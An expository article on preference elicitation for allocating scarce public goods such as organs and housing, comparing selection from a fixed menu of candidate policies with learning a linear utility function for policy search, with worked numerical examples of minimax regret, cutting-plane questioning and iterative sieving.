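# Choosing among fixed candidate policies or learning a utility function for policy search

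## Policies, outcomes and two ways of asking people what they want

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they value, usually so that someone can decide on their behalf. It matters most where a public body has to ration a scarce good. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 100,000 people are on US waiting lists for organs. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports that over 66,000 people in Los Angeles are without a home on any given night, while only 22,769 housing units became available in a year. Any rule for allocating such goods does well on some counts and badly on others. One rule may save more years of life while another gives poorer patients a fairer chance, and data alone cannot determine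 which is better.

An agency can use people's answers about what they want in two ways. It can draw up a short list of candidate policies and use the answers to choose among them. Or it can turn the answers into a formula for how good any result would be, and have a computer search for the policy whose result scores highest.

### From policies to outcome profiles

A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each case. Vayanos and colleagues describe one that Los Angeles has for single homeless adults. A survey gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Those who score 12 or more should get permanent supportive housing, those who score 7 or less should get short-term help with rent, and those in between may get either.

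An *objective* is a measured policy result that people care about, such as the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. It describes the whole system over time, so a patient's age is not an objective, although the share of older patients who receive a transplant could be. The *outcome profile* of a policy is the vector of its results on all the objectives, x = (x₁, x₂, …). By convention, each result is scaled from 0 to 1 and higher is better, so the scale is reversed for objectives where less is better, such as the distance a donor heart travels.

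The *feasible set* contains every outcome profile that some available policy can achieve. Scarcity limits this set. For example, the Los Angeles rule, taken literally, is not feasible because the city has too few homes to give people in each score band what the rule prescribes. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the feasible set for heart transplants also changes with the supply of donors, the patients on the list, clinical practice and the class of policies under consideration.

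A *menu* is a fixed, finite list of candidate policies from which someone will choose one. According to Vayanos and colleagues, the committee that oversees kidney allocation in the United States usually works this way, considering a limited number of candidate policies at its meetings.

The *Pareto front* is the set of feasible profiles for which no other feasible profile is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. If one policy saves 80% of patients and another saves 75% while treating groups no more equally, the second policy's profile is not on the front.

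Choosing among the profiles on the front requires a value judgement. A *utility function* u(x) expresses that judgement by giving each profile a number, which is higher for profiles the person prefers. The usual form is a *linear utility*, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results: u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where w is the vector of weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change any ranking, and most authors make the weights sum to one.

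Linearity limits which preferences the utility function can represent. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of 0.3 on the first objective always makes up for a loss of 0.7 on the second, however little of the second is left. No set of weights can represent the preferences of someone who insists on a minimum level of fairness before counting lives saved.

### An example with two objectives

Suppose a policy has two objectives, survival (x₁) and equal access (x₂), and the feasible set is the quarter disc of profiles with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 and neither coordinate negative. Its Pareto front is the curved edge, where x₁² + x₂² = 1. The profile (0.5, 0.5) is feasible but not on the front, because (0.7, 0.7) is also feasible and is better on both objectives.

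An agency has prepared a menu of three policies. Policy A puts everything into survival and has the profile (1, 0), policy C puts everything into equal access and has the profile (0, 1), and policy B is a compromise at (0.6, 0.8). All three lie on the front, so none of them is wasteful.

A person with weights (0.7, 0.3) gets a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 from policy A, 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66 from B and 0.30 from C, so A is the best policy on the menu. The best profile in the whole quarter disc lies on the edge in the direction of the weights. Dividing the weights by their length, √0.58, gives its position, about (0.919, 0.394), and its utility is √0.58, or about 0.762. This person would accept slightly lower survival than A provides in return for much more equality of access, but no policy on the menu has that combination.

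*Regret* is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the option taken, so its size depends on which options count as available.

| Profile | Utility at weights (0.7, 0.3) | Regret against the menu | Regret against the feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.062 |
| B = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.660 | 0.040 | 0.102 |
| C = (0, 1) | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.462 |
| Best feasible, (0.919, 0.394) | 0.762 | not on the menu | 0 |

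A is the best of the three candidates on the menu, but it falls about 8% short of what was achievable. That figure depends on the shape of the disc and the positions of the three candidates. With a real menu, the loss could be much larger or almost zero.

Regret can also be used to choose a policy before anyone knows the weights. *Minimax regret* means taking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the agency knows only that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A has a regret of 1 for a person who cares only about equal access, and C has a regret of 1 for a person who cares only about survival. B's regret relative to the best option on the menu is never more than 0.4, so minimax regret selects B. Once the agency learns that the weights are (0.7, 0.3), it should switch to A.

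*Policy search* means using a computer to find the policy with the highest utility in a large class of policies. For the quarter disc, this takes one line of algebra. Real feasible sets don't come with a formula, so the computer has to try out rules of some chosen type, such as small decision trees. It estimates each rule's outcome profile from past records or a simulation, and moves towards rules with higher utility. The policies it can find depend on the type of rule its designers allowed.

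### What a question can put side by side

The standard way to ask people what they want in this field is the *pairwise comparison*, in which a person sees two options and says which they prefer. People find this easier than stating weights directly. The options can be single decisions, whole policies or outcome profiles, and the type of option strongly affects what the answers can be used for.

A researcher can ask people about single decisions, such as whether patient A or patient B should get an organ. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people online to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Each participant judged all 28 pairs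 of the eight possible patients. The young, healthy patient who drank rarely won 94% of their comparisons. Freedman and colleagues estimated a priority weight for each type of patient from the answers, and used the weights only to break ties between plans that already achieved the maximum number of transplants.

A variant asks people to compare the attributes that go into a decision. For the points systems now used to allocate lungs in the United States, participants saw pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and said which should matter more when all else is equal. More recently, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation to see whether computer models can capture how people reach such judgements at all.

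In a question about whole policies, people choose whether the agency should adopt policy A or policy B. Few people can judge a policy by reading it, so the question normally describes each one by its attributes. In the housing work of Vayanos and colleagues, these include outcomes, such as how many people are still housed after a year, and features of the policy itself, such as how many branches its decision tree has.

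People comparing outcome profiles are not shown the rule. In one question from the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues, participants chose between a profile with 9.7 years of life gained per donor and 53.5% one-year survival on the waiting list, and one with 10.4 years, 67.4% survival and slightly fewer transplants. Both profiles also included figures for fairness and travel. Participants did not need to know which policy would produce either profile, and perhaps no policy could.

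The case for asking about outcomes rests on a distinction between means and ends, which Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) drew for kidney exchange in *FutureMatch*. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Dickerson and Sandholm had experts state the end, such as maximising the survival of transplanted kidneys over time, and left the means to software. The software used US records going back to 1987 to learn how good each possible match would be. It also learned a "potential" for each kind of patient and donor pair, reflecting what the pair could contribute to later matches, and turned these potentials into weights for the matching program.

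*FutureMatch* reports, from experience running a national exchange, that people handle that second task poorly. A donor with blood type O can give to patients of every blood type, so using that donor today may leave several patients without a match next month, but a choice between patient A and patient B doesn't show this. Tests on data from a real exchange suggest that the means can matter as much as the end. Even when *FutureMatch* had to enforce equity, it was more efficient than conventional matching that pursued efficiency alone but looked only at the current pool of patients.

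Dickerson and Sandholm applied the distinction to optimisation. Zilberstein and colleagues extend it to the questions people are asked. They argue that asking which patient should come first makes people design the mechanism, when they should be asked for the goal. The answers also don't give an optimiser an objective for the system as a whole. A similar practical lesson appears in slides on redrawing the districts for liver allocation, published by the Krell Institute, which recommend letting decision-makers concentrate on principles and objectives instead of constructing or criticising ad hoc policies.

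This seems right for the trade-offs that show up in results, but people also care about the rule itself. Most participants Freedman and colleagues asked did not accept race as a ground for ranking patients, and someone may hold that view whatever the outcomes are. Questions about outcomes miss this view unless the designers forbid the search to use race or add a feature of the rule to the things compared. Vayanos and colleagues add the number of protected characteristics a housing policy uses.

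### Picking from a list or searching for a policy

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney described the choice between a list and a search in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), before the work on organs and housing. In alternative-focused thinking, as he calls it, people find out what options they have and then take the best one. Keeney complains that most decision methods look for the best item on a list drawn up beforehand, and he asks, "But where does this list come from?" In value-focused thinking, people decide what they want and then work out how to get it. Keeney gives the example of John, a student about to graduate, who interviews with six firms that recruit on campus, gets three offers and two good prospects, and then agonises over five jobs that other people defined. If John had started with the skills he wanted to learn and the kind of place where he wanted to live, he could have pursued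 jobs that were never on the list.

Keeney admits that starting from values takes more time and harder thought. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney recommends considering values first, then going back and forth between values and options.

The menu approach takes a list M of candidate policies and uses people's answers to find the member of M with the highest u(x). The search approach uses the answers to estimate u(x) itself, then uses an optimiser to search the feasible set for the highest estimated value.

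Both approaches learn weights. Vayanos and colleagues choose from a menu, but they also assume a linear utility, use each answer to rule out some weights, and recommend a policy based on the weights that remain. Suppose the person in the example says that A is better than B. Then w₁ must exceed 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, so if the weights sum to one, w₁ is above two-thirds. By asking about only two policies on its list, the agency has learned something about the person's values in general.

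Using optimisation does not distinguish the two approaches either, since Vayanos and colleagues produced their 25 candidate housing policies by running an optimiser on randomly drawn weights. Under both approaches, the *query set*, meaning the options that may appear in questions, can differ from the set of policies open to choice. An agency might ask about hypothetical profiles and then choose from a menu, or ask about existing policies and then search for a new one.

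The approaches differ in the set of policies to which the result must apply. With a menu, the answers only need to identify the best of a few known candidates. In the example, learning that A is better than B is enough, because A also beats C whenever w₁ is above two-thirds. The same answer leaves the result of a policy search much less certain. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.95, 0.05) both fit the answer and make A the best item on the menu, but the best feasible profile is (0.919, 0.394) for the first and about (0.999, 0.053) for the second, which is nearly identical to A.

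## Choosing from a fixed list of candidate policies

An agency that only has to choose from a list can stop asking questions once one policy on it is good enough under every set of weights that still fits the answers. Vayanos and colleagues used this idea in a method called *robust active preference elicitation*. A computer picks the questions that will help most with the final choice, and it judges both questions and recommendations by the worst case consistent with the answers so far. The method is meant for a policymaker who will answer about ten questions on policies with 10 or 20 attributes. Ten answers are too few to determine 20 weights, but they may be enough to choose well from 25 policies.

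### From answers to a set of possible weights

The method represents each policy as a vector x of its attributes. A person's utility for the policy is the weighted sum from before, w·x, plus a small random shock, since people don't always judge the same policy in exactly the same way. The weights w are unknown, so the method tracks the set W of weights that remain possible. At the start, W might contain every vector of non-negative weights that sum to one. If the designers can't tell whether people want more or less of some attribute, they can let every weight range from −1 to 1 instead. Either way, W is a *polyhedron*, a shape with flat sides, and it remains one as the answers come in.

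If a person accurately answers that they prefer policy x to policy y, w·(x − y) cannot be negative, so the computer can cut away all the weights that make it negative. For the earlier menu of A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), W begins as the interval of w₁ from 0 to 1, and the answer that A is better than B cuts it to the interval from 2/3 to 1. Cutting-plane methods, which aim to learn the whole utility function, use the same kind of cut.

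Real answers contain slips, so Vayanos and colleagues give each answer some slack. If a person prefers x to y in question k, the computer concludes only that

w·(x − y) ≥ −εₖ.

If the person has no preference, it concludes that w·(x − y) lies between −εₖ and εₖ. The slacks cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed a *budget* Γ:

ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 0.1 and the single answer that A is better than B, w₁ has to be at least 0.583 instead of 0.667.

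The budget limits the total size of the slips, not their number. A person can go wrong between two policies of nearly equal value, but not between two that they value very differently. An earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair caps the number of wrong answers instead, which Vayanos and colleagues consider too cautious because it allows for mistakes that people are unlikely to make. If the shocks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they suggest setting

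Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where K is the number of questions, p is the desired probability of staying within the budget and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for computing normal probabilities. For ten questions with σ = 0.025 and p = 0.9, Γ comes to about 0.14. A smaller budget gives sharper recommendations but makes it more likely that the computer will cut away the person's true weights. Someone who misreads a question about two very different policies will exceed almost any sensible budget.

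### Two rules for making a recommendation

After the last answer, the computer has to recommend something from the *recommendation set* R, which contains the policies open to choice. It knows only that the weights are somewhere in W. Vayanos and colleagues consider two rules. *Max-min utility* finds the lowest utility that each policy could have under the remaining weights, and recommends the policy for which that figure is highest:

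max over x in R of [ min over w in W of w·x ].

Minimax regret, the rule from the earlier example, compares each policy x with every rival x′ in R:

min over x in R of [ max over w in W and x′ in R of (w·x′ − w·x) ].

The two rules can disagree after a single answer. If a person prefers A to B when Γ is 0.1, w₁ lies between 0.583 and 1. The utility of A is w₁, so it could be as low as 0.583. The utility of B is 0.8 − 0.2w₁, which never falls below 0.6. Max-min utility therefore recommends B, even though the person said A is better. Minimax regret recommends A, because its regret is at most 0.1, while B would have a regret of 0.4 for a person who cares only about survival. Vayanos and colleagues use minimax regret in their housing study on the grounds that it usually gives less conservative results.

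### Choosing which questions to ask

The best question is the one that most improves the recommendation even if the answer turns out to be the least helpful one. For the menu of three policies and a person who makes no slips, the calculation gives these results:

| Question | Guaranteed utility after the least helpful answer | Largest regret after the least helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.400 |
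| A or B? | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| A or C? | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| B or C? | 0.600 | 0.400 |

Asking about B and C might not help under either rule, since a person who prefers B to C could still care only about survival. Asking about A and C halves the largest regret but does not raise the guaranteed utility. An agency should therefore choose its decision rule before it writes the questionnaire. Vayanos and colleagues also found that the best questions depend on the rule when they tested larger, randomly generated problems. Questions optimised for regret left a worst-case regret of 0.53 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.58 for questions optimised for utility. Guaranteed utility was 0.84 with the questions optimised for utility and 0.75 with those optimised for regret.

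If everyone must get the same paper questionnaire, the agency must choose all the questions in advance. A list of 25 policies has 300 possible pairs, and there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose ten of them. Vayanos and colleagues avoid checking them all by rewriting the problem as a mixed-binary linear program, an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve. If a computer asks the questions one at a time, it can adapt to the answers. Planning the whole sequence would be harder still, so the computer picks each question as if it were the last.

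On the randomly generated problems, they scaled guaranteed utility so that 0 is the level without any questions and 1 is the level with full knowledge of the weights. After ten adaptive questions, their method guaranteed 0.91 in the worst simulated case, compared with 0.54 for random questions and 0.50 for the best of four published methods. Its advantage is mainly in the guarantee. One of the four, an ellipsoidal method by Sauré and Vielma, did slightly better on the average true rank of the recommended item after ten questions, with 4.0 against 4.3 for their method.

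### Separating what people see from what the agency can choose

The query set in this method is always a finite list, but the recommendation set can differ from it. Under max-min utility, the recommendation set can be defined by linear constraints on yes-or-no variables instead of a list, so it can contain every solution to a problem such as assigning people to homes. The computer then searches this large set to make its recommendation, which is effectively policy search.

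Minimax regret requires more computation because it compares each policy with every alternative, and the optimization program needs a separate block of constraints for each alternative. Vayanos and colleagues therefore require a finite recommendation set when they use it. Their housing study has a short list of policies partly because they preferred this decision rule.

They also prove that no question can raise the guaranteed (max-min) utility if the recommendation set is convex, meaning that any blend of two available profiles is also available. In the example with three policies, policy B alone guarantees 0.6, and asking "A or B?" raises the guarantee to 0.667. But suppose the agency can use a lottery that selects B with probability 5/6 and A with probability 1/6. The average profile is then (0.667, 0.667), which is worth 0.667 whatever the weights, so the agency gets the same guarantee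 as it would from the best question without asking anything.

This result covers only the least helpful answers, so questions can still improve the choice for most people. It also does not hold for regret. In the quarter disc of feasible profiles from the earlier example, choosing (0.707, 0.707) guarantees a utility of 0.707 without any questions. A person who cares only about survival would lose 0.293 under that choice, which the agency could avoid by asking.

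### Housing policies in Los Angeles

A committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which coordinates housing for homeless people in the county, found that Black and White people receive housing at equal rates, but Black people return to homelessness about twice as often. An agency that looked only at who gets a home would miss that difference. For the housing study, Vayanos and colleagues therefore measured policies by what happens to people afterwards.

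The researchers estimated 17 attributes of each policy from records of 22,165 single adults whom agencies in 16 communities assessed between 2015 and 2018. The records include survey answers, the kind of help each person received and whether the person still had housing a year later. One attribute is the number of people still housed after a year, and two describe how simple the policy's decision tree is. The other 14 concern fairness. They cover the results for three racial, four age and three gender groups, the result for the worst-off group in each of those categories, and the number of protected characteristics the tree uses.

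The team generated the 25 candidate policies by policy search rather than taking them from the housing authority. For each one, they drew 17 random weights and a depth of one to three levels, then ran an optimiser to find the best feasible decision tree of that depth for those weights. Each candidate is therefore the best feasible tree of its depth for an imaginary person with those weights, and the questions are used to find which of the 25 suits the real person best.

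The way the team drew the weights affects which policies are on the list. A uniform draw gives each attribute the same average weight, so the overall number of people still housed gets about 6% and the 14 fairness attributes together get about 82%. This favors fairness less than the percentages suggest, because ten of those 14 attributes also improve when more people keep their homes. Still, the list might have no policy designed for an agency with unusual priorities, and asking the agency more questions would not add one.

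Nobody had put any of the 25 policies into practice, so the team had to estimate what each would have achieved. They used a *doubly robust* estimator, which predicts how each person would have fared under the policy and then corrects the predictions using people who received that kind of help. It works if either the model that predicts outcomes or the model that predicts who receives which help is right. It also requires the records to contain everything that influenced both the help people got and how they fared. Vayanos and colleagues think this mostly holds, although case workers sometimes use information that isn't in the database. The models can also be unfair. With a standard decision-tree method, error rates differed by more than 75 percentage points between some groups, so the team switched to a method that limits such gaps.

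This study tested the method on 50 simulated respondents with randomly drawn weights. When they answered consistently, the method found each respondent's best policy among the 25 after seven questions. When their answers contained noise (σ = 0.025), the recommended policy always ranked sixth or better. When all questions were chosen in advance, one well-chosen question achieved a lower worst-case regret than ten random questions did on average. Assuming the wrong amount of noise changed the worst-case rank by about half a place on average with adaptive questioning, and by about 2.4 places with questions chosen in advance.

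The simulation is good evidence that the computer chooses useful questions for people with linear utilities. It doesn't show whether officials have linear utilities, because the team gave them to the simulated respondents. It is also hard to say how serious a sixth-place recommendation would be, since it would hardly matter if the person valued the top six policies almost equally.

### Rating kidney allocation policies

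The US kidney committee already chooses from a fixed list of candidate policies. Before choosing one, it looks at simulated results such as the number of recipients in each age group and the number of deaths by gender. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2025) developed a method to help with that choice in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*.

Researchers ran 20 candidate policies through the simulator that the committee relies on. Each policy is a points formula based on the patient's age, time on dialysis, expected years of life gained from a transplant, and difficulty of finding a compatible donor. The researchers recorded 22 outcomes for each policy, so a committee member comparing all 20 would face a table of 440 numbers.

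The respondent rates policies one at a time instead of comparing two. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that anyone could like a policy. A precise rating is more informative than a comparison because the computer can infer roughly what the policy's utility is, rather than only which of two utilities is higher. As in the housing study, the computer allows for a total error of Γ and recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

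Since a rating can take any value, the computer cannot plan for every possible set of ratings. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu have it prepare a small number of recommendations in advance and pick the best one once the ratings are in. When it could prepare more than five recommendations, the questions it chose beat randomly chosen ones over 90% of the time.

They scaled regret so that 1 is the worst case with no questions and no errors, and 0 is the worst case after the respondent has rated all 20 policies without error. Eight ratings had the following effect:

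| Total error allowed (Γ) | Worst-case regret with no questions | Worst-case regret after eight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.90 |

An allowance of 0.1 is small, since a single rating that is off by a tenth of the scale uses it up. With that allowance, the possible regret after eight ratings is nearly as high as it would be with no questions and no allowance for error. It seems unlikely that committee members could rate eight complicated policies so precisely, particularly on a scale that requires them to imagine how much anyone could like a policy. These figures are worst-case calculations, and no committee member gave any ratings. They suggest that comparisons are safer than ratings for a real committee, even though each comparison reveals less.

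### A trial with people

Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm*, tried the pairwise method on real respondents, using policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. The menu again had 25 decision-tree policies, which the team generated at random and described by 16 attributes. They recruited 250 people online and analysed the answers of 193.

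Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones. The computer recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant then chose between the two. Of the 155 people who had a strict preference, 94 chose the policy based on the robust method's questions and 61 chose the other. If people had picked blindly, a gap that large would occur about 1% of the time.

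The final question makes this a better test than the simulations because it doesn't depend on the utility model. If linear weights had described what participants wanted very poorly, participants would have had little reason to favour one recommendation over the other. But the advantage is modest. Almost two in five of those with a preference chose the policy based on random questions, and another 38 people had no strict preference. Nobody compared all 25 policies, so the trial doesn't show whether the winning policy was the participant's favourite. The participants also weren't responsible for hospitals. Officials who know the subject might answer more consistently, or might have firmer views that fit a linear formula less well.

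### Choosing without a utility function

If the objectives are few, people can compare the options and choose for themselves. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach to algorithms that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Developers first generate a family of models along the Pareto front. Designers and users then explore the trade-offs in an interactive display and pick the model they find most acceptable, so nobody has to estimate weights for the objectives.

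For one of the trade-offs, Yu and colleagues used records of 3,000 defendants, half of them Black and half White. A model can wrongly predict that a defendant will reoffend, or fail to predict that one will. The researchers counted each kind of error separately for the two groups and used the larger of the two differences between the groups as their measure of unfairness. They used counts instead of rates because counts are easier to explain to people without technical training.

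A model at the accurate end of the front made 1,253 total errors and had a disparity of 158. At the fair end, the disparity fell to 21 but total errors rose to 1,651. Reducing the disparity by 137 added 398 errors. A designer can decide whether that is worthwhile without first combining fairness and accuracy into a single score.

The team tested the displays in a large online experiment and in interviews with experts. The displays improved people's understanding of the trade-offs, and participants could find a model they considered acceptable, though their choices varied widely. Almost half of the participants also changed their stated trust in prediction algorithms, some upwards and some downwards. A person who learns that a fairer algorithm makes hundreds more errors may have good reason to trust it less, so the falls in trust should not be counted as a failure of the method.

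This way of choosing also suits people who insist on a minimum level of fairness, which linear weights cannot express. Someone who wants the disparity to stay below 50 can look for the most accurate model that meets that condition. This works well because two objectives fit on one curve. No chart makes 17 or 22 objectives as easy to understand, so a few well-chosen questions are more useful with that many.

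### The case for a menu

The strongest reason to use a fixed list is that an agency can have every policy vetted before anyone chooses, without needing a theory of what people value. Lawyers can check whether each policy is legal, doctors can look for cases it would handle badly, and analysts can run all of them through the same simulator. If the public objects to using race, the agency can remove every policy that uses it before asking any questions about preferences.

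A fixed list also limits the damage from mistaken answers, because the computer can only recommend policies the agency has already vetted, however wrong its estimate of a person's weights. The protection depends on how bad the worst policy on the list is. In the example with three policies, a person with weights of (0.7, 0.3) who ended up with C would lose 0.4 compared with the best policy on the list. An agency can improve the protection by removing weak candidates.

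Finally, people can check the recommendation directly. After ten questions, an official can compare the winning policy with two or three close rivals and overrule the computer. The utility function then only shortens the list, and a flaw in it matters less because a person makes the final judgement.

These advantages depend on someone inspecting the policies. An optimiser can produce 25 decision trees without anyone reading them, and the housing policies had passed only a statistical test on old records. Vayanos and colleagues chose small trees partly because an official can read three levels of branching. Under the search approach of Zilberstein and colleagues, the official has one policy to inspect but cannot see it until the questions are over.

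## Learning a utility function from comparisons

Policy search needs more information from people's answers than choosing from a list does, because the computer may have to rank policies that nobody has thought of yet. Zilberstein and colleagues designed an algorithm for this purpose that learns utility weights without a list of policies. A person compares hypothetical outcome profiles, and the algorithm is meant to use the answers to estimate the weights to within a chosen error ε.

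### Questions about hypothetical profiles

The query set is the positive part of the unit sphere. It contains every profile x that has no negative coordinates and satisfies x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² = 1, where d is the number of objectives. With two objectives, this is the curved edge of the quarter disc in the earlier example. In that example the curve was also the Pareto front, but in general the sphere is unrelated to what policies can achieve. Some of its profiles may be unachievable, and others may be worse than what the agency already delivers.

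The sphere is convenient because no profile on it beats another on every objective, so each question involves a trade-off. With any number of objectives, a person's favourite profile on the sphere also points in the direction of their weights, so we can find the weights by finding that profile. In the example, the best profile for a person with weights (0.7, 0.3) was (0.919, 0.394), which is the weight vector divided by its length.

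For this reason, part of the algorithm uses weights scaled to have length one instead of to sum to one. The two forms describe the same preferences, but converting an estimate from one to the other can multiply its error by up to √d for d objectives, or about 2.4 for six.

A person can choose either profile or answer that the two are too close to call. The computer allows for errors in the answers much as the menu method does, but it gives each answer the same margin of error δ instead of dividing one total margin among them.

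### Cutting down the set of weights

In the first phase, each answer removes part of the set W of possible weights, as before. But the computer can now construct any question, and it chooses questions to make W small in every direction.

The computer first finds the *analytic centre* of W, the point that maximises the product of its margins on all the constraints, so it lies well away from every edge. The computer then constructs two profiles that someone with weights exactly at the centre would value equally. Whichever profile the person being asked prefers, the cut passes through the centre (or close to it, if δ is above zero) and removes a large piece of W.

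With two objectives, this can be worked out by hand. Before any answers, the only constraints are that w₁ and w₂ are not negative. The centre maximises w₁w₂, which gives (0.5, 0.5), or (0.707, 0.707) after division by its length. The direction at right angles to it is (0.707, −0.707). Zilberstein and colleagues place the two profiles a distance γ = 0.3 apart, which means moving

τ = γ/√(4 − γ²) ≈ 0.152

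each way along that direction and rescaling both results to length one. The profiles are (0.805, 0.593) and (0.593, 0.805), where the first number is survival and the second is equal access.

A person with weights (0.7, 0.3) values these profiles at 0.742 and 0.657, so they choose the first. The difference between the profiles is (0.212, −0.212). If the person makes no errors, 0.212(w₁ − w₂) cannot be negative, so w₁ must be at least 0.5, which rules out half of the original range. With the margin of δ = 0.01 that the team used for real participants, the lower bound on w₁ would be 0.476.

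The new constraint now counts towards the centre, which maximises w₁w₂(w₁ − w₂) and moves to w₁ = 0.789. Continuing without errors gives these results:

| Question | w₁ at the centre | Profile with more survival | Profile with more equal access | Difference in utility for this person | Range of w₁ after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | (0.805, 0.593) | (0.593, 0.805) | 0.085 | 0.500 to 1 |
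| 2 | 0.789 | (0.994, 0.111) | (0.916, 0.401) | 0.033 | 0.500 to 0.789 |
| 3 | 0.633 | (0.930, 0.367) | (0.779, 0.626) | 0.028 | 0.633 to 0.789 |

Three answers cut the range of w₁ from 1 to 0.156. The questions also became harder to answer, because the difference in utility between the profiles fell by two-thirds. Balanced questions have this drawback because, as the estimate improves, the computer asks about profiles the person values almost equally, and people are most likely to get those questions wrong.

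With two objectives there is only one direction in which to separate the profiles, but with six there are many. The computer picks the direction in which the logarithm of the product of margins curves least around the centre, which is roughly the direction in which W is longest.

This phase works well in practice, but nobody can say in advance how many questions it will take. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe the same gap in a closely related method from market research, where it was an open question whether the method always narrows the weights down to a single point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which may leave W thin but still long. Wei and colleagues avoid this by fixing a set of cuts at right angles to each other and constructing questions that produce them. They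 prove that each full set of cuts shrinks the diameter of W by at least a constant factor, provided that people make no errors. Zilberstein and colleagues also found that their first phase could stall when they wanted high accuracy, so they added a second phase of a different kind.

### Ruling out profiles by sorting a few of them

The second phase comes from Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*. They studied how to find the best member of a large set when the only permitted question is which of two members is better. Zilberstein and colleagues apply their method to a finite set of profiles spread so densely over the sphere that every point has one within ε/√2. For six objectives and ε = 0.05, this takes millions of profiles. One of them must be close to the person's favourite, and the computer finds it by *iterative sieving*:

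1. It draws a random sample of about 2k profiles from those still in the running, and adds the best profile found so far.
2. It asks the person enough comparisons to sort the sample from best to worst.
3. It works out which other profiles cannot beat the winner of the sample, and discards them without asking about them.
4. It repeats these steps until no more than 2k profiles remain, then asks the person to compare those to find the best.

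The third step does most of the work. Suppose the sample contains the two profiles from the first question above, and the person prefers (0.805, 0.593) to (0.593, 0.805). The computer wants to know whether (0, 1), the profile of policy C, could still be the favourite. The winner minus C is (0.805, −0.407), and this can be written as

1.92 × (0.212, −0.212) + (0.398, 0).

The vector (0.212, −0.212) is the difference between the two sorted profiles, so the person's answer implies that its utility is non-negative. The remainder, (0.398, 0), is extra survival with no loss. C therefore cannot beat the winner, whatever the weights are.

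Cohen-Addad and colleagues call the set of all differences that follow from a sorted sample in this way its *envelope*. Their version uses only multiples of the sorted differences. Zilberstein and colleagues enlarge it by also allowing pure improvements. A linear program can test whether a profile is ruled out, and their computer tested millions of profiles in seconds.

The number k depends on the *conic dimension* of the set, which is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which no profile's comparison with the first one follows from the order of the profiles before it. If k is at least that large, each round removes at least half the profiles on average. To see why, suppose we go through all N profiles from best to worst, and each one enters the sample with probability 2k/N. Whenever a profile that the computer could not rule out enters the sample, it extends such a sequence,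 which can never have more than k members. The expected number of survivors times 2k/N is therefore at most k, so on average at most N/2 profiles survive.

Errors do more harm in this phase because the multipliers magnify them. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the person's comparison would become 0.019 in the conclusion about C, and long chains of inference could make it much larger. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore set a limit B of 4 and discard a profile only if the multipliers add up to no more than B. A profile that the computer wrongly discards can then be better than the winner by at most 4δ plus a small tolerance. However, this restriction may mean that each round removes fewer profiles, so the proven limit on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

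Sieving also works on any other finite set, such as outcomes from policy simulations. Used this way, it chooses among fixed candidates by finding the best profile in the set.

### Combining the two phases

The hybrid algorithm starts with a fixed number of cutting-plane questions, T, which the team set at 30. If W is then small enough, the algorithm stops and returns the centre. Otherwise it takes the profile closest in direction to the centre as its provisional winner. Before the next question, it discards every profile that cannot beat this winner under any weights left in W.

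Sieving then begins with far fewer profiles. In each round, the computer discards a profile if the envelope rules it out, or if no weights that fit both the earlier cuts and the new order would make it better than the winner. The second test is safe if all the person's answers were right, because their true weights are then among those that remain, and a profile that is no better than the winner under any of the remaining weights is no better under the true ones.

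### How many questions it can take

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the hybrid algorithm's estimate is within a distance ε of the true weights when both have length one. An error of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 3 degrees, and would put the estimate of w₁ for the person in the example between about 0.67 and 0.73. In the proof, using a finite set of profiles loses at most ε²/4 in utility, and sieving loses at most another ε²/4. Moving from the favourite profile to another one on the unit sphere loses half the squared distance between them, so a total loss of at most ε²/2 means that the distance is at most ε.

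The expected number of questions is at most

O(d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))) + T.

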